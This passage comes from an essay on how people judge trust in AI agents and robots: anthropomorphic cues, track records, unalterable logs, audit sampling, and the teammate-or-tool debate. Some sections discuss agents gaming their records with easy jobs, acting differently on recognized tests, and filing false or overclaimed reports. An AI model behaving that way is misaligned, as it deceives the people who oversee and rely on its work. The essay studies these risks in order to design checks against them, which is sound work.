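| Voice | 0.13 |
| Language | 0.22 |
| Face, including eye gaze | 0.17–0.28 |
| Movement | 0.20–0.31 |
| All cues together | 0.14–0.17 |

The overall correlation between the cues and trust was 0.14 to 0.17, so the cues accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in trust. In a second analysis of 25 studies, the cues had a similarly small effect on the feeling of being with another social being (0.17 to 0.18). Some studies reported that a result was not significant but gave no figure. The lower number in each range includes those results as zero, and the higher number leaves them out.

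Xu and colleagues excluded studies that measured trust by behaviour, such as the amount of money people gave a robot, so these figures don't show how much the cues change reliance. They also stopped collecting studies in May 2020, before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask an AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser came in eight versions, which varied its image (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or a bot number) and its writing style (warm or mechanical). Style had the clearest effect on how human the adviser seemed, but the effect was small (4.0 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale), and the name made no difference.

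None of the features significantly changed people's trust in the adviser's competence or their emotional trust in it. Yet people who saw the adviser as more human-like did trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that the design works indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. They can't establish this from their data, because people rated the adviser's human-likeness and their trust in it in the same questionnaire. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might have rated both highly.

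The results for perceived risk are also mixed. People who had more trust in the adviser's competence thought its recommendation less risky, and the statistical model linked human-likeness to lower perceived risk through this trust, most strongly among people who knew little about finance. But the model also linked human-likeness to higher perceived risk, and this link grew stronger with financial knowledge. Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like rated its recommendation as very slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10). The paper's summary says that emotional trust also reduced perceived risk, but in the main analysis emotional trust went with slightly higher risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a human name and face make investors careless, though novices who take a human manner for competence may need more protection than experts.

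### When human-like cues help people coordinate

Human-like cues can still be useful when they carry information about the task. Lyons and Havig (2014) suggest in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* that a robot's gaze can show what it is attending to, and that its appearance should match its function so that people don't expect a machine built for loading crates to hold a conversation. They also cite research in which automated tools worked better when they were polite and didn't interrupt people. A voice can also help, since a colleague can listen without looking away from the work.

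Whether a cue informs people or only reassures them depends on what controls it. If a robot's eyes turn towards the object its camera is tracking, a colleague who sees them pointing away from an obstacle knows that the robot may not have noticed it. If the eyes follow the nearest face, they look equally attentive whether or not the robot has noticed the obstacle. Legible movement is also useful because it varies with the robot's goal.

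Other cues raise trust without any such link. Lyons and Havig propose that a robot could tell people its recommendation is "in your best interests" based on its assessment of their goals. This may make the robot seem more benevolent, as they expect, but a robot that had misjudged those goals would say the same thing. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which participants found a robot with a standard British accent more credible than robots with regional accents, although an accent has no bearing on a robot's abilities. In another study they describe, a robot called Pepper made errors, and warm language offset the damage to people's impressions of it. That may make the robot more pleasant to work with, but it also weakens the feedback that would have prompted people to check its work.

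### Track records

An agent's past results are better evidence of trustworthiness than its manner, because an unreliable agent can't easily produce a long series of good results. But the series needs to be longer than people may expect. An agent that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of completing 30 jobs in a row without failing. To rule out a 1% failure rate with similar confidence, a colleague would need to see about 300 jobs without a failure.

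The record also has to cover the same agent and the same kind of work. A human colleague's experience stays with them, whereas a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name or voice. An agent, or the company selling it, may also build a good record by taking easy jobs. A success rate is therefore better evidence if someone else chose the jobs, or if the record describes how hard they were.

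People may also change their behaviour when they know it is being recorded. In an experiment reported in *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Székely (2014) first had participants choose how generous to be without knowing that others would later use their choice to judge them. They then studied whether people who learn that their actions carry such information try to alter it. A choice is better evidence of character when the person doesn't expect to be judged on it, because otherwise it may be a performance. For the same reason, records of an AI agent's ordinary work are better evidence than results from tests that the agent might recognize as tests.

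### Logs that the agent cannot rewrite

Attaching a log of what the agent did moves its report away from unverifiable claims and closer to communication in which a party can withhold information but can't lie. Economists have found that withholding then becomes difficult too. Suppose people know that three agents fail 2%, 10% and 18% of the time, but not which is which, and each agent can show its log or keep it private. If all three keep their logs private, people assume each fails 10% of the time, the average. The best agent therefore gains by showing its log. People then assume that the other two fail 14% of the time on average, so the middle agent shows its log as well. Only the worst agent keeps its log private, and people can infer that it fails 18% of the time.

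This argument works only if people know that every agent has a log and could easily show it. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't show a log might not have one, or the log might contain private data. A missing log is therefore more informative when a manager makes logs a standard condition of the work.

The log must also come from software that the agent can't alter, because a log the agent writes itself is just another self-report. Even an accurate log covers only what the software recorded, so it may show that the agent opened a file but not that it understood the contents. Logs can still expose many overclaims, especially when another program compares them with the agent's report.

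That help matters because people may not make good use of evidence on their own. Mao and colleagues showed 306 people original texts next to translations. Some translations were easy to read, and the researchers had revised others to keep more of the original. With simple stories, people rated the more faithful translations higher. With complex literary and philosophical prose, they showed no reliable preference, even though the original was on the screen. Their trust in the system followed a similar pattern.

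### Outside audits

An auditor can supply the skill and time that an individual colleague lacks. Checking a small random sample of an agent's reports will probably reveal frequent problems, but it can't rule out a rare and serious failure. If 20 of 100 reports are false, an auditor who checks ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only two are false, the chance falls to 19%.

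Audits may also deter false claims. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models impostors who pretend to belong to a group and targets who try to detect them. The number of impostors and the effort targets put into detection depend on each other. A simplified version for work reports shows how the two can stabilize. Suppose that a reviewer loses 1 point by checking a report, which always exposes a false one, and 20 points by accepting a false report.

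- If more than 5% of reports are false, checking is worth the cost. People check more, and false reports become less profitable.
- If fewer than 5% are false, checking isn't worth the cost. People check less, and false reports return.

The rate therefore tends towards 5%. It doesn't depend on how much an agent gains from a false report. A larger gain leads people to check more often, but the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile stays the same. If accepting a false report caused a loss of 100, the rate would be 1%. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* similarly concludes that the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching impostors, and that it can be low even when detection is only moderately accurate and the stakes are high.

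That result assumes that impostors notice the risk of detection and respond to it. An AI agent may not, unless its developers train it on what the auditors find. Without that training, audits measure the problem without deterring it. The auditors also need to be trustworthy. If the developer chooses and pays them, and decides which version of the agent they see, a developer with something to hide can get a favourable audit more easily.

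### Teammate or tool?

Track records, logs and audits mostly show whether an agent is competent and honest. People also want teammates who care about them and the shared goal, and researchers disagree about whether a machine could be a teammate in that sense.

Sceptics think comparing machines to human teammates misleads people. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they may prove untrustworthy as teammates and people may reject them. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recommends that designers build powerful tools under human control instead of artificial partners, because people and organisations have to take responsibility for what machines do. In one study described by Xu and colleagues, people who worked with a human-like robot felt less responsible for the task than those who worked with a machine-like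 one, which gives some support to Shneiderman's concern.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is, but that many distinguish it from mere reliance. A friend who breaks a promise betrays us, while a shelf that collapses only annoys us. Beckert writes that he can trust his friends or his bank but not his bike, because trust requires a party that is free to let him down and would gain by doing so. He accepts that people can sensibly talk of trusting an aeroplane if they mean the mechanics who maintain it. On that view, people who trust an AI agent are trusting its developers.

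Defenders of teaming reply that an agent that makes its own decisions is unlike a bike. Lyons and Havig point out that a rescue drone may leave its planned route to look for survivors. If its operators don't know why, they may override it and undo a good decision. So, as with any teammate, they need to know its goals, how it divides the work with them and whether it recognizes the limits of the situation. Klein and colleagues' requirements for joint activity support a similar argument, since an agent can be predictable and directable whether or not it has feelings.

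Much of this dispute is about the word "teammate", but there is also a practical question of whether knowing that an agent has something like good will would help people predict what it will do. A track record covers situations like those the agent has already faced. In a new situation, it would help to know that the agent tends to protect its user's interests even when doing so earns it less reward. Researchers can test for that tendency without deciding whether the agent cares about anyone, by putting it in situations where the user's interests conflict with its reward, much as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

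Passing many varied tests of this kind would be better evidence of an agent's good will than any expression of care. Until an agent has passed them, a team can still ask it to act like a good teammate, for example by announcing its next move, accepting direction and warning early of trouble. Meanwhile, the team can decide how much to check the agent's work the same way it would for a tool.
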